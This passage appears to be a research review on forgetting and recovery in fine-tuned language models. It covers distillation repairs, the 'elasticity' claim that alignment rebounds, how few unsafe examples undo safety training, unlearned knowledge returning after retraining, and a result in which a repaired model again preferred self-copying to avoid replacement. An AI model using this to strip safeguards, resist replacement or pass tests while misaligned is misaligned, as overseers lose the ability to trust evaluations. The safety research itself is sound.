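The repair used on-policy distillation, with the damaged assistant as the student. The student generated answers to the chat requests, and each token's grade was its log-probability under the original model minus its log-probability under the student. Each update made tokens with positive grades more likely and tokens with negative grades less likely, and the student then generated new answers.

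Suppose a prompt asks for a bulleted list. The damaged student opens with "The" 60% of the time and with a bullet 20% of the time. For the original model, those rates are 5% and 90%. The grade is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, when the student writes "The", and log(0.90/0.20), or about +1.5, when it writes a bullet.

Each grade covers only one token, given everything before it. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gives low grades to the phrases that begin this approach, but doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the text before it.

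The grade, averaged over the student's own answers, is −KL(student ‖ teacher). On-policy distillation therefore has the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but with the reward set to zero and the teacher as the reference. Thinking Machines note that implementing it can take a one-line change to reinforcement learning code that already has a KL penalty. Kickstarting uses a similar teacher term but keeps the game's reward.

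With no reward, the multiplier exp(r/β) is 1 for every response, so the optimum is the teacher for any β above zero. The company's teacher scores 18% on company knowledge. The objective did not protect what the assistant had learned from the documents, so for that knowledge the repair was training without an anchor. The knowledge survived, probably because ordinary chat requests rarely involve it.

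### Training on the model's own answers

The chat data in the 70/30 mix came from the original model, but training a model on its own answers can still harm it. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer the Tulu 3 requests and then fine-tuned the same model on those answers. Instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate, even though the expected KL divergence was zero because the data matched the model's own distribution.

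The divergence is zero only on average. As in the example with "Hello" and "Good morning", a small batch may contain none of the rarer answers, in which case it pushes the model toward the common ones. These pushes cancel over many batches, but each one changes weights that other behaviors also depend on.

Thinking Machines' explanation for the decline seems incomplete. They propose that after the first update the stored answers no longer come from the current model, so training becomes off-policy and errors build up. But the original distribution still minimizes the average loss on answers sampled from it, so on average those answers pull a drifting model back. Random variation between batches can still keep the model some distance away as long as the learning rate stays high. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the decline leveled off, but the model didn't recover before training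 ended.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forgetting in Language Models* that training on a model's own samples has the same average gradient as a forward KL penalty towards that model, but a noisier one, because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer. The penalty instead uses the original model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write code in a hardware language, the penalty almost eliminated forgetting, even when they computed it on text the model had generated itself.

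On-policy distillation avoids this noise once the student matches the teacher. The two then assign the same log-probability to every token, so every grade is zero and the weights don't change, whichever tokens the student samples. Ordinary fine-tuning still raises the probability of each token in the data.

### Why smaller updates didn't help

Thinking Machines also used LoRA to train the assistant on documents. The assistant learned less about the company and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

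LoRA restricts the form of a weight update but doesn't limit its effect on behavior. In a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a rank-32 LoRA update trains two thin matrices with 262,144 values between them, about 1.6% of the layer's total, but their product can change all 16.8 million weights. If a behavior is sensitive to only a few directions, as refusals seem to be, even a low-rank update can easily disturb it. Nothing in the training loss keeps the update away from those directions.

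LoRA can reduce the damage from fine-tuning, but it doesn't reliably preserve a particular behavior. In several of Guo and colleagues' runs, it protected refusals better than full fine-tuning did. But when Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a small model trained on general web text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA could severely damage Qwen chat models even with very small datasets and few training steps. Adding a KL penalty towards the initial model, together with text similar to its pretraining data, almost eliminated this damage.

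### What recovery proves

During recovery, the teacher supplied the instruction-following behavior again, token by token, and a student that had never had it might have learned it too. The assistant's recovery therefore doesn't establish that the ability had remained in its weights.

Two of Thinking Machines' other experiments show how much a student can learn this way. In the first, the company used 70 steps of reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no assistant training, on mathematics, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's score on a mathematics competition in under 10 steps. In the second, the student trained on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 5,120 graded answers, and roughly matched its teacher. So fast recovery from little data doesn't show that a student has retained its earlier behavior.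 A useful control would be to give the base model the same document training and repair, and test whether it learns to follow instructions as quickly.

Another control is to repair the model with data that doesn't contain the lost skill. In experiments from May 2026, researchers fine-tuned several chat models on a weaker Llama model's answers to everyday requests. Some of the chat models then did much worse on hard mathematics problems. The researchers then trained them on a small number of everyday answers that each had written before the damage, and most of the lost performance usually came back. Everyday answers teach very little competition mathematics, so most of the ability must have survived.

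The researchers think the models did worse because they had adopted the Llama model's style of reasoning and reasoned badly in it. Without training it further, they gave a damaged Qwen model the beginning of the original model's solution and let it continue. As this opening got longer, the damaged model's score rose much faster than the scores of Llama models did, so the opening helped by more than giving away part of the solution. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly after training that updated all its weights.

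*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports a similar recovery in one of the models from *Model Spec Midtraining*. Li and colleagues had trained Qwen3-32B on answers written by Claude that expressed a philosophy of impermanence, partly to make the model less inclined to protect itself. This training also lowered its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Further training on Qwen's own answers to generic instructions brought the score back up.

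The source of the answers seems to matter more than the extra practice. De la Fuente and Conmy preserved most of the GPQA score when they mixed Qwen's answers into the original training, but not when they used Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions.

Repairing the model afterward also undid much of what Li and colleagues had taught it. In simulated tasks, the model again became more willing to let someone die or to copy itself elsewhere to avoid replacement. At the worst point, a model trained only on the Claude-written answers had lost 88% of its improvement, while one trained first on documents about the philosophy had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the large gap suggests that the early documents made the new behavior more durable. Mixing in Qwen's own answers from the start preserved both the GPQA score and the new behavior.

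The company assistant, in contrast, kept its new knowledge during the repair. Company facts rarely affect an ordinary chat answer, but a general outlook can affect many answers, so training on the original model's answers may directly counteract that outlook. The two repairs also used different methods, on-policy distillation in one and ordinary fine-tuning in the other.

### Repairing a loss or preventing it

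Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested Thinking Machines' repair on larger losses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science questions, software tool use or medical questions, then distilled from the original model on general prompts. They compared this with their own method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which is meant to prevent the loss. The table shows average scores on six older benchmarks, where the original model scored 65.5.

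| New task | SFT | SFT, then repair | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 53.4 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 56.0 | 63.7 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 60.2 | 62.6 | 65.4 |

The repair recovered between 45% and 81% of the loss and changed scores on the new tasks by at most 0.2 points. Instruction following had suffered most from the science training, falling from 74.3 to 35.3, and the repair raised it only to 52.9. So a severe loss may be much harder to reverse than the six points the company assistant lost.

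SDFT is a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher also sees an example answer to each question. On the tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when it saw the examples. The model with examples had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples, so the student had a closer target to learn from.

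This teacher doesn't stay fixed. Its weights are a running average of the student's, and after each step they become

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\phi$$

where θ is the student's weights and φ the teacher's. With α = 0.01, the starting weights make up 37% of the average after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. A frozen teacher kept training stable but led to lower final scores, because it didn't reflect what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable. SDFT therefore has no lasting anchor to the original model, yet average scores on the older benchmarks fell by no more than a point. It also takes about four times as long as SFT, and on a 3-billion-parameter model it did worse than SFT on the new task.

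SDFT's advantage depends partly on how researchers tune SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method by performance on the new task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) chose them by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in older abilities, including refusals.

| New task | Gain, SFT | Loss, SFT | Gain, SDFT | Loss, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
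| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT was clearly better only on the bar exam. When Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT for science performance alone, it gained another 2.2 points on science but lost another 7.1 on older abilities. The gentler settings generally had lower learning rates and smaller batches. A lower learning rate makes each random push smaller, which fits the explanation of why a model's own answers can damage it.

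Joshi and colleagues also retested the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B trained on general knowledge. With different settings, SFT matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting. This weakens the earlier evidence that a lower learning rate can't close the gap between the two methods.

Most of the losses were on tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a solution to a mathematics problem. Multiple-choice scores held up better. The models may therefore have kept much of their knowledge and become worse at expressing it, as in the experiments with unfamiliar reasoning styles.

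### Repairs between training stages

Some developers now build this kind of repair into the training of large models. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model for coding and agentic tasks, describes successive rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, agentic tasks and general conversation. The developers removed the KL penalty from the reasoning round to speed up learning. They added a final stage to recover skills that had faded, using the models saved at the end of earlier stages as teachers. The prompts came from those models' training. A grade from the teacher replaced the usual comparison among 32 answers to the same prompt, so the model needed to generate only one answer per prompt.

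In effect, GLM-5's developers went without an anchor during training and added one at the end. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that they didn't compare this sequence with a single joint distillation stage on the same training budget. It also reports that Nemotron-Cascade 2 has a distillation stage between rounds of reinforcement learning, so that later rounds start from a repaired model.

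Other developers use the same technique to combine skills. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from several specialist models, each trained further in one field. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven such teachers and a student trained with neither a task reward nor a KL penalty towards a reference model, so the teachers provided all of the training signal. The specialists are usually the same size as the student and share its base model, but they teach it skills it may never have had, so their success is weak evidence about whether lost behavior is still stored.

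A model can also lose skills within a single round of reinforcement learning. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) saves a copy of the model every 10 steps and picks teachers from the copies that solve problems the current student gets wrong. The student starts as the copy with the highest average score, so it can learn from versions of itself that are weaker overall.

The method failed on agentic search tasks in *ACLArena* (2026), where training collapsed when the model from the previous stage served as the teacher. The paper attributes the collapse to reverse KL, which works well when the teacher assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. A search agent often has several reasonable next steps, and reverse KL penalizes a student very little for dropping all but one of them.

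## Reversal and faster relearning under further fine-tuning

The repairs in the previous section brought back earlier behavior because the developers chose an earlier model as the teacher. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further fine-tuning also tends to pull a language model back towards the behavior it had after pretraining, even when nobody intends it. They call this *elasticity* and compare the model to a stretched spring. If they are right, pretraining acts like an anchor that developers can't remove, and a model that loses its deliberate anchor will drift in a predictable direction.

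Elasticity has two parts. *Resistance* is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, so that training it away from that distribution is harder than training it back. *Rebound* is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly when trained in the opposite direction, and faster the more fine-tuning it has had. The formal definition also requires the return to take far less data than the original fine-tuning.

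The main experiments on elasticity use no anchor at any stage. They train a model to show a behavior, then train it on something else and measure how quickly the behavior disappears.

### The compression argument

A language model's predictions can help store text in fewer bits. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 12.5% takes three. Training that improves the model's predictions therefore also improves compression.

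Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compressor with limited capacity that has to handle several datasets at once. It learns how common each response is in the combined data, where each dataset counts in proportion to its size. Their theorem has three datasets: a very large one for pretraining, a much smaller one for alignment, and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and l the size of the new data divided by the size of the alignment data. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how many bits the model needs for the pretraining and alignment data, the theorem states that

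$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}<0,\qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}>0$$

where Θ means "of the same order as". In words, adding a little new data makes the alignment data harder to compress and the pretraining data slightly easier, and the effect on the alignment data is about k times as large. With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3 million tokens of alignment data, k would be a million. The comparison with springs comes from this ratio. When two springs hang in a chain, the same force stretches the softer one further, and here a small dataset corresponds to a soft spring.

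The ratio follows from the assumptions, but the signs don't. Let x₁ and x₂ be how common a response is in the pretraining and alignment data, relative to the average response. At one step, the proof replaces kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁, which drops a term at least as large as the one it keeps. With that term restored, the rates for large k and small l are approximately

$$\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[1/x_1]-1}{k^2},\qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}\approx-\frac{\mathbb{E}[1/x_1]-1}{k}$$

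Since x₁ averages 1, the average of 1/x₁ is above 1 whenever some responses are more common than others. Both signs are therefore the opposite of those in the theorem, and a little unrelated data would make the alignment data slightly *easier* to compress. Intuitively, pretraining dominates the combined data, so responses that are rare in pretraining get very little probability. Unrelated new data raises their probability a little, which makes any other dataset that contains them easier to compress.

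Even with the right signs, the theorem would not prove the main claim, because it describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, while real models are trained on them one after another. The loss in the last stage includes neither the pretraining data nor the alignment data, so the sizes of those datasets can matter only through the weights that earlier training produced, and the theorem doesn't describe those weights.

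If a million examples comply with a certain kind of request and a thousand refuse, a model that fits them jointly would refuse about 0.1% of the time, but a model that trains on the thousand refusals last can end up refusing almost always. In McCloskey and Cohen's experiment with sums, the two sets were the same size, so joint training would have favored neither, yet the network lost the first set completely after training on the second.

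The claim that new training moves the weights back towards the pretrained model, rather than somewhere else, needs proof. The spring analogy doesn't support it, because a fine-tuned model's weights, unlike a stretched spring that has been released, stay where they are until someone trains the model again.

### Evidence for a pull towards pretraining

Elasticity may still be an empirical pattern despite the theorem's problems. To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on everyday instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved a version after each third of the data. They had the saved versions answer new questions, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and vice versa. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later version was trained on the earlier version's answers. With Llama2-7B and everyday instructions, the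 loss was 0.167 when the third version was trained on the first version's answers, and 0.235 in the other direction. In the closest comparison, the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

This is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining. The two directions use different texts, and the earlier versions' answers may simply be easier to predict. The later version was also trained from the earlier one, so it was returning to behavior it had already learned. None of these comparisons involved training a model on the pretrained model's answers.

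In the rebound experiments, the researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models with more positive or safe training scored higher at first but lower after the opposite training. Their scores dropped quickly and then leveled off. The pattern was the same for film reviews when the order was reversed, and when the second stage used one of four methods based on rewards or preferences.

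Ji and colleagues also counted the unsafe examples needed to bring a safety-trained model back to within a KL divergence of 0.01 of its base model.

| Safe examples | Llama2-7B, KL from base | Llama2-7B, unsafe examples to return | Gemma-2B, KL from base | Gemma-2B, unsafe examples to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 | 0.18 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 | 0.21 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 | 0.24 | 709 |
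| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 | 0.25 | 598 |

With ten times as much safe training, the models started further from the base model but needed 24% and 35% fewer unsafe examples to return to it. Undoing 10,000 safe examples with 729 unsafe ones meets the formal definition of elasticity, which requires the reversal to use far less data than the original training, but undoing 1,000 with 961 hardly does.

Training on unsafe answers predictably undoes safety training, since unsafe answers directly contradict safe ones. Surprisingly, more safety training made the return to unsafe behavior faster. If every model went back along the same path at the same speed, the one with the most safety training would take longest because it started furthest away. The longer safety training must therefore have changed something else that speeds up later learning.

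The reversal might be faster because the model has already trained on similar text. A model trained on 10,000 positive film reviews has learned how film reviews are written, so training on negative ones only has to change the sentiment. Training a model on neutral reviews first would help to distinguish this explanation from a tendency to return to pretrained behavior, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

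Rebound also grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the trained behavior faster at first and then more slowly. To test the effect of pretraining, the researchers used versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. At 0.1 trillion, negative examples barely changed the model's behavior. The effect was clear at 0.5 trillion and became stronger with more pretraining.

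The result for pretraining data fits the role of k, which grows with the size of the pretraining data, but the result for model size doesn't follow from k. Both results could also occur without any pull towards pretraining if more capable models learn faster from a given number of examples. Larger models also don't always lose more, since they lost less than smaller ones in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*.

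### Harmless data as a test

Fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety is a better test, because it doesn't directly teach the opposite behavior. Bach and colleagues did this with fifths of the Dolly dataset, then measured each model's KL divergence from the pretrained model and from the chat model it started as.

| Model | Examples | KL from pretrained model | KL from chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
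| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gradients near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradients near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples that weakened refusals most also left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But people wrote Dolly's answers, and pretraining text is also mostly human writing. Training on Dolly could bring a model closer to its pretrained version because the data resembles what that version predicts, even if the model has no inherent tendency to revert. Training on answers from another chat model would be a useful comparison.

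Bach and colleagues also looked for the pull in the weights. For the 1,000 weights that alignment training had changed most in each part of the network, they compared each example's gradient with the direction from the chat model back to the pretrained one. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the cosine similarity was 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those near the median. There was no difference in the middle layers. Such a small difference can't explain much of the gap in harmful answers between the two groups, and Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

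### Rebound as a matter of concentration

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain reversal without referring to pretraining data. They define alignment as the probability, S, that the model gives an aligned response, such as a safe answer to a dangerous request. They then derive how S changes after a small step of SFT. In the simplest case, the model gives a one-token response to a single prompt, and training on one response doesn't affect the others except by taking probability from them. The change is then

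$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{-S\,C_{+}+(1-S)\,C_{-}}_{\text{rebound force}}+\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_y p(y)\,\big(\pi_{+}(y)-\pi_{-}(y)\big)}_{\text{driving force}}\Big]$$

Here η is the learning rate and p(y) is how often response y appears in the training data. π₊ is the model's distribution over aligned responses alone, scaled to sum to one, and π₋ is the same for non-aligned responses. The concentration C₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities in π₊. It is 1 if all the probability is on one aligned response, and 0.1 if the probability is spread evenly over ten. C₋ is the same sum for π₋.

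Suppose a model gives aligned responses 90% of the time, and the concentration of its non-aligned responses is 0.1. If all its aligned responses follow one template, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If it spreads them evenly over ten responses, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.08.

A model that concentrates its probability on one refusal is easier to push away from refusing than one that refuses in many ways. This is because each SFT step raises the scores of the responses in the data and lowers every response's score in proportion to its current probability. Per unit of learning rate, the score of a single refusal template with a probability of 90% drops by 0.9, while the scores of ten refusals with 9% each drop by only 0.09 each. In both cases, the scores of ten non-aligned responses with 1% each drop by 0.01 each. The rebound force is the difference between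 the drop for a refusal and the drop for a non-aligned response, which is 0.89 with one template and 0.08 with ten refusals.

"Force" is a slightly misleading name, because the model doesn't change without training data. If the data consists of fresh samples from the model itself, the driving force exactly cancels the rebound force and S stays the same on average, as in the example with "Hello" and "Good morning". The rebound force can reverse a behavior only when the new data supports that behavior less strongly than the model currently favors it.

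The formula doesn't include the pretrained model, so the point where the rebound force is zero doesn't depend on how the model behaved before fine-tuning. The force is zero when S·C₊ equals (1 − S)·C₋, which happens at 50% aligned responses if both groups are equally concentrated, and at about 9% with one aligned template and ten non-aligned responses. So the rebound force can explain why a strongly trained behavior is easy to weaken, but not why a model should stop at its old baseline. It also pushes a model that misbehaves 90% of the time back towards good behavior.

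For longer responses, the formula adds up the changes at every token, each weighted by its own factor S(1 − S), where S is now the chance that a response with this beginning will turn out aligned. The factor is 0.25 when both outcomes are equally likely and about 0.01 when one is 99% certain. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", the outcome is nearly settled, so changes to later tokens have little effect. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mainly through the first few tokens.

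### How fast behaviors reverse

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, after brief SFT on Alpaca to make them follow instructions. They trained the models on one kind of response, then on the opposite kind, with 8,192 examples per stage. The safety test used safe answers first and unsafe ones second. The second test covered emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training can lead to broad misbehavior, and used bad advice first and correct advice second. The third test used positive and negative film reviews, in both orders.

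The models quickly returned to their baseline in all three tests, regardless of how long the first stage lasted. Misaligned behavior was no more stable than safe behavior, and a few steps of training on correct advice removed most of it. This goes against the idea that alignment is uniquely fragile. But training on opposite data teaches the reversal directly, so these runs show how quickly a behavior can be removed. They don't show that the model tends to return to its baseline by itself.

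To test the role of concentration, the researchers prepared four sets of safe responses to the same harmful requests. The first repeated a single refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The second used ten standard refusals. The third contained Qwen3-8B's own safe answers, and the fourth those answers rewritten in ten styles, from technical to poetic.

Models trained on more varied responses reached higher safety scores. Further training on unsafe answers made models with narrower training lose safety faster, even when compared at the same safety score. The same was true when the second stage used Alpaca, which contains no unsafe answers.

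These results agree with the theory, but other explanations are possible. Qwen's full answers differ from the templates in length and content as well as variety. They may also teach the model more than how to open a response, and Qi and colleagues found that training beyond the opening made refusals last longer. The models were tested on the requests they had trained on, so it's unclear how much the benefit of variety carries over to new ones.

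The Alpaca stage also isn't fully neutral, because all the models had trained on Alpaca before they learned to refuse. This stage returned them to the data that had produced their baseline. Harmless data that the models had never seen would be a fairer test of what happens when nothing in training concerns safety.

### Faster relearning

Huang and colleagues also trained the models on the original kind of data a second time. They started each run from a point in the second stage where the score had returned to within half a percentage point of its baseline for safety and sentiment, and within three points for misalignment. Models with a longer first stage relearned the behavior faster in every setting, although all started from about the same score.

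This faster relearning is the "savings" that Ebbinghaus measured in human memory. Guo and colleagues also restored refusals quickly, but they lacked the comparison made here, between models that differ mainly in how long they had practiced the behavior before losing it. The robot arm, by contrast, relearned its lost stages slowly, though it had a very different network and far more training in between.

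Training can leave a trace in a model even after its score returns to the original level, because the score measures only how often the model gives an aligned response, not which one it gives. Suppose a base model refuses 10% of the time and uses ten refusals equally often, at 1% each. Fine-tuning teaches it one of these refusals, and later training brings the total back to 10%. A test that counts refusals would find no difference between this model and the original, even if the taught refusal now has a probability of 9.1% and the other nine have 0.1% each.

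The difference appears when training on the taught refusal resumes. The driving force is then 0.1 for the base model and 0.91 for the model with a history. If both models comply in ten equally likely ways, the refusal rate at first rises about five times as fast in the model with a history, even with the rebound force included.

Huang and colleagues looked for such a trace in Gemma-2-2B. After the model's behavior had returned to baseline, they measured the average log-probability per token it assigned to the first-stage data. The table gives averages over three runs. Values closer to zero mean the model assigns the text a higher probability, and the zero-step column shows the base model.

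| First-stage data | 0 steps | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Bad advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full return to baseline behavior, the geometric mean per-token probability of the safe answers was still about 40% higher than under the base model. This probability rose with the length of the first stage, with some noise in the case of bad advice.

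Part of the gap between the base model and the others comes from the second stage. Training on negative reviews also teaches a model to predict positive ones, since both are film reviews, and the base model was trained on neither. For positive reviews, most of the increase came between 0 and 128 first-stage steps, and going from 128 to 1,024 added only 0.019. The steady rise with more first-stage training is better evidence of a trace. Training a base model on only the second-stage data would show how much of the initial jump comes from that stage.

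A trace like this doesn't necessarily conflict with Ji and colleagues' finding that models can return to within a KL divergence of 0.01 from the base model. Rare responses contribute little to KL divergence. If a response's probability doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the probabilities of all other responses fall in proportion, the divergence is less than 0.001. A model can therefore be very close to its base model by this measure and still have a head start in relearning particular responses.

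Faster relearning also doesn't prove that a model has kept a general inclination to be safe. In the example with ten refusals, only a preference for one wording remains. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of data in the first and third stages, and the safe answers in both came from the same model, so what remained could be largely familiarity with that model's style. Measuring how fast the model relearns from a different writer's safe answers to new requests would test whether it kept anything more general.

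The same effect applies to bad behavior. Models that were trained on bad advice and then recovered through training on correct advice became misaligned again faster if their first exposure had been longer. A developer who repairs a misaligned model this way could see normal scores on every behavioral test and still have a model that is unusually easy to misalign again. The misalignment test had only 44 prompts, so its curves are less precise than the others.

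### The stable-kernel assumption

In a real network, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to different prompts. The full formula describes these effects with a *kernel*, a table of how strongly an update at one token changes the model's scores at another. In the theory, training on ordinary questions can affect refusals through this kernel. Huang and colleagues assume that the pattern of these interactions stays roughly the same during fine-tuning. They didn't measure the kernel or the two forces, which would be impractical in models this large, so their experiments test only the theory's general predictions.

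The assumption is most plausible when the weights change little. Huang and colleagues used learning rates between 0.0000002 and 0.000001, 20 to 100 times lower than the rate in Bach and colleagues' Dolly experiment. They say it's unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

A stable kernel also rules out the curving path that Springer and colleagues proposed as a cause of lost refusals. With a fixed kernel, an update that doesn't affect refusals at the start of training wouldn't affect them later. Researchers could test the two accounts by applying the same small mathematics update to copies of a model saved at different points in a long run. If the update harms refusals much more in the later copies, the kernel has changed and the formula no longer applies.

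## What later training hides and what it removes

A model that relearns a lost behavior unusually fast may have kept much of it. Models may also keep abilities that developers deliberately tried to remove. If later training has only hidden an ability, a little more training can bring it back, even unintentionally.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) provided early evidence from models trained on artificial tasks with known rules. Fine-tuning rarely changed the models' underlying abilities and usually added a small transformation on top, which the paper calls a "wrapper". A hidden ability came back within a few steps of training on a task that needed it.

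### Facts that come back

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities while leaving the rest of the model intact. Asking the model questions afterward can show that it no longer gives the answers, but not that the knowledge is gone. Retraining it on the same facts isn't conclusive either, because that may teach it the facts again.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) collected facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of historical events, and split them into five parts. They trained Llama 3 8B to forget all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Because the four parts don't reveal the facts in the fifth, any recovery on the fifth must come from information still in the weights.

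They tried three unlearning methods on facts from pretraining, and considered only runs that lowered accuracy on other material by 5% or less. After retraining, the models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached with the same retraining. Guessing inflates this ratio somewhat. For example, if the original scored 65% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 57%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 32 points out of 40, or about 80%. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived.

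The result was different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model randomly generated birthdays, then made it forget them. For two of the three forgetting methods, the ratio was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so there was apparently little left to recover.

The figure could also be low because the test misses well-hidden facts. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the birthdays were still present. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of those birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from about 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

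Later training may erase what a model learned recently but only hide what it learned in pretraining. That would help explain why refusals, which models learn late, are easier to lose than the knowledge they are meant to withhold. However, the evidence for erasure comes from one set of invented facts, and Huang and colleagues found traces of fine-tuned behavior even after a full return to baseline.

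Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also accidentally restore unlearned knowledge, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), just as it can weaken refusals. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a study in which Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning is about as fragile as safety fine-tuning because both mainly hide knowledge.

### The same outputs from different weights

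Unlearning might fail only because the methods are crude. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an idealized version. They trained a small, 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another model of the same design on the English alone. The second model, which they call the oracle, shows what perfect removal of Korean would look like.

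Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. The two models now behaved almost identically, but when they were both trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where a larger model was supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

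A third model started from random weights and learned from the same oracle on the same text. It also came close to zero divergence, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The difference in learning speed therefore seems to come from the starting weights. Small remaining differences in the outputs may also have contributed, since average divergence can be low even when rare responses have changed.

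Any anchor that compares outputs has trouble distinguishing a model that lacks an ability from one that suppresses it. The KL penalty is nearly the same for both, although they can respond very differently to further training. Similarly, using on-policy distillation to restore a model's original outputs may leave a recently learned bad behavior easy to revive.

### A student that starts from random weights

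Developers rarely have an oracle, because training one means finding and removing all the unwanted material in an enormous collection of text. Lee and colleagues therefore instead used a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning. One of their unlearning methods increases the model's error on the unwanted text, another pushes its predictions on that text towards random guessing, and a third disrupts its internal activity.

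Random guessing worked best in arithmetic. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Lee and colleagues then trained a new, randomly initialized network of the same design to match this suppressed model's probabilities on the original training text. They call the procedure Unlearn-and-Distill.

The new student kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than its teacher did. In some cases it was almost as slow as an oracle, a model that had never trained on the unwanted data. The student lacks the teacher's head start, but nothing in it prevents relearning. In the forum discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the researchers note that even the arithmetic oracle reached 50% accuracy under their strongest retraining.

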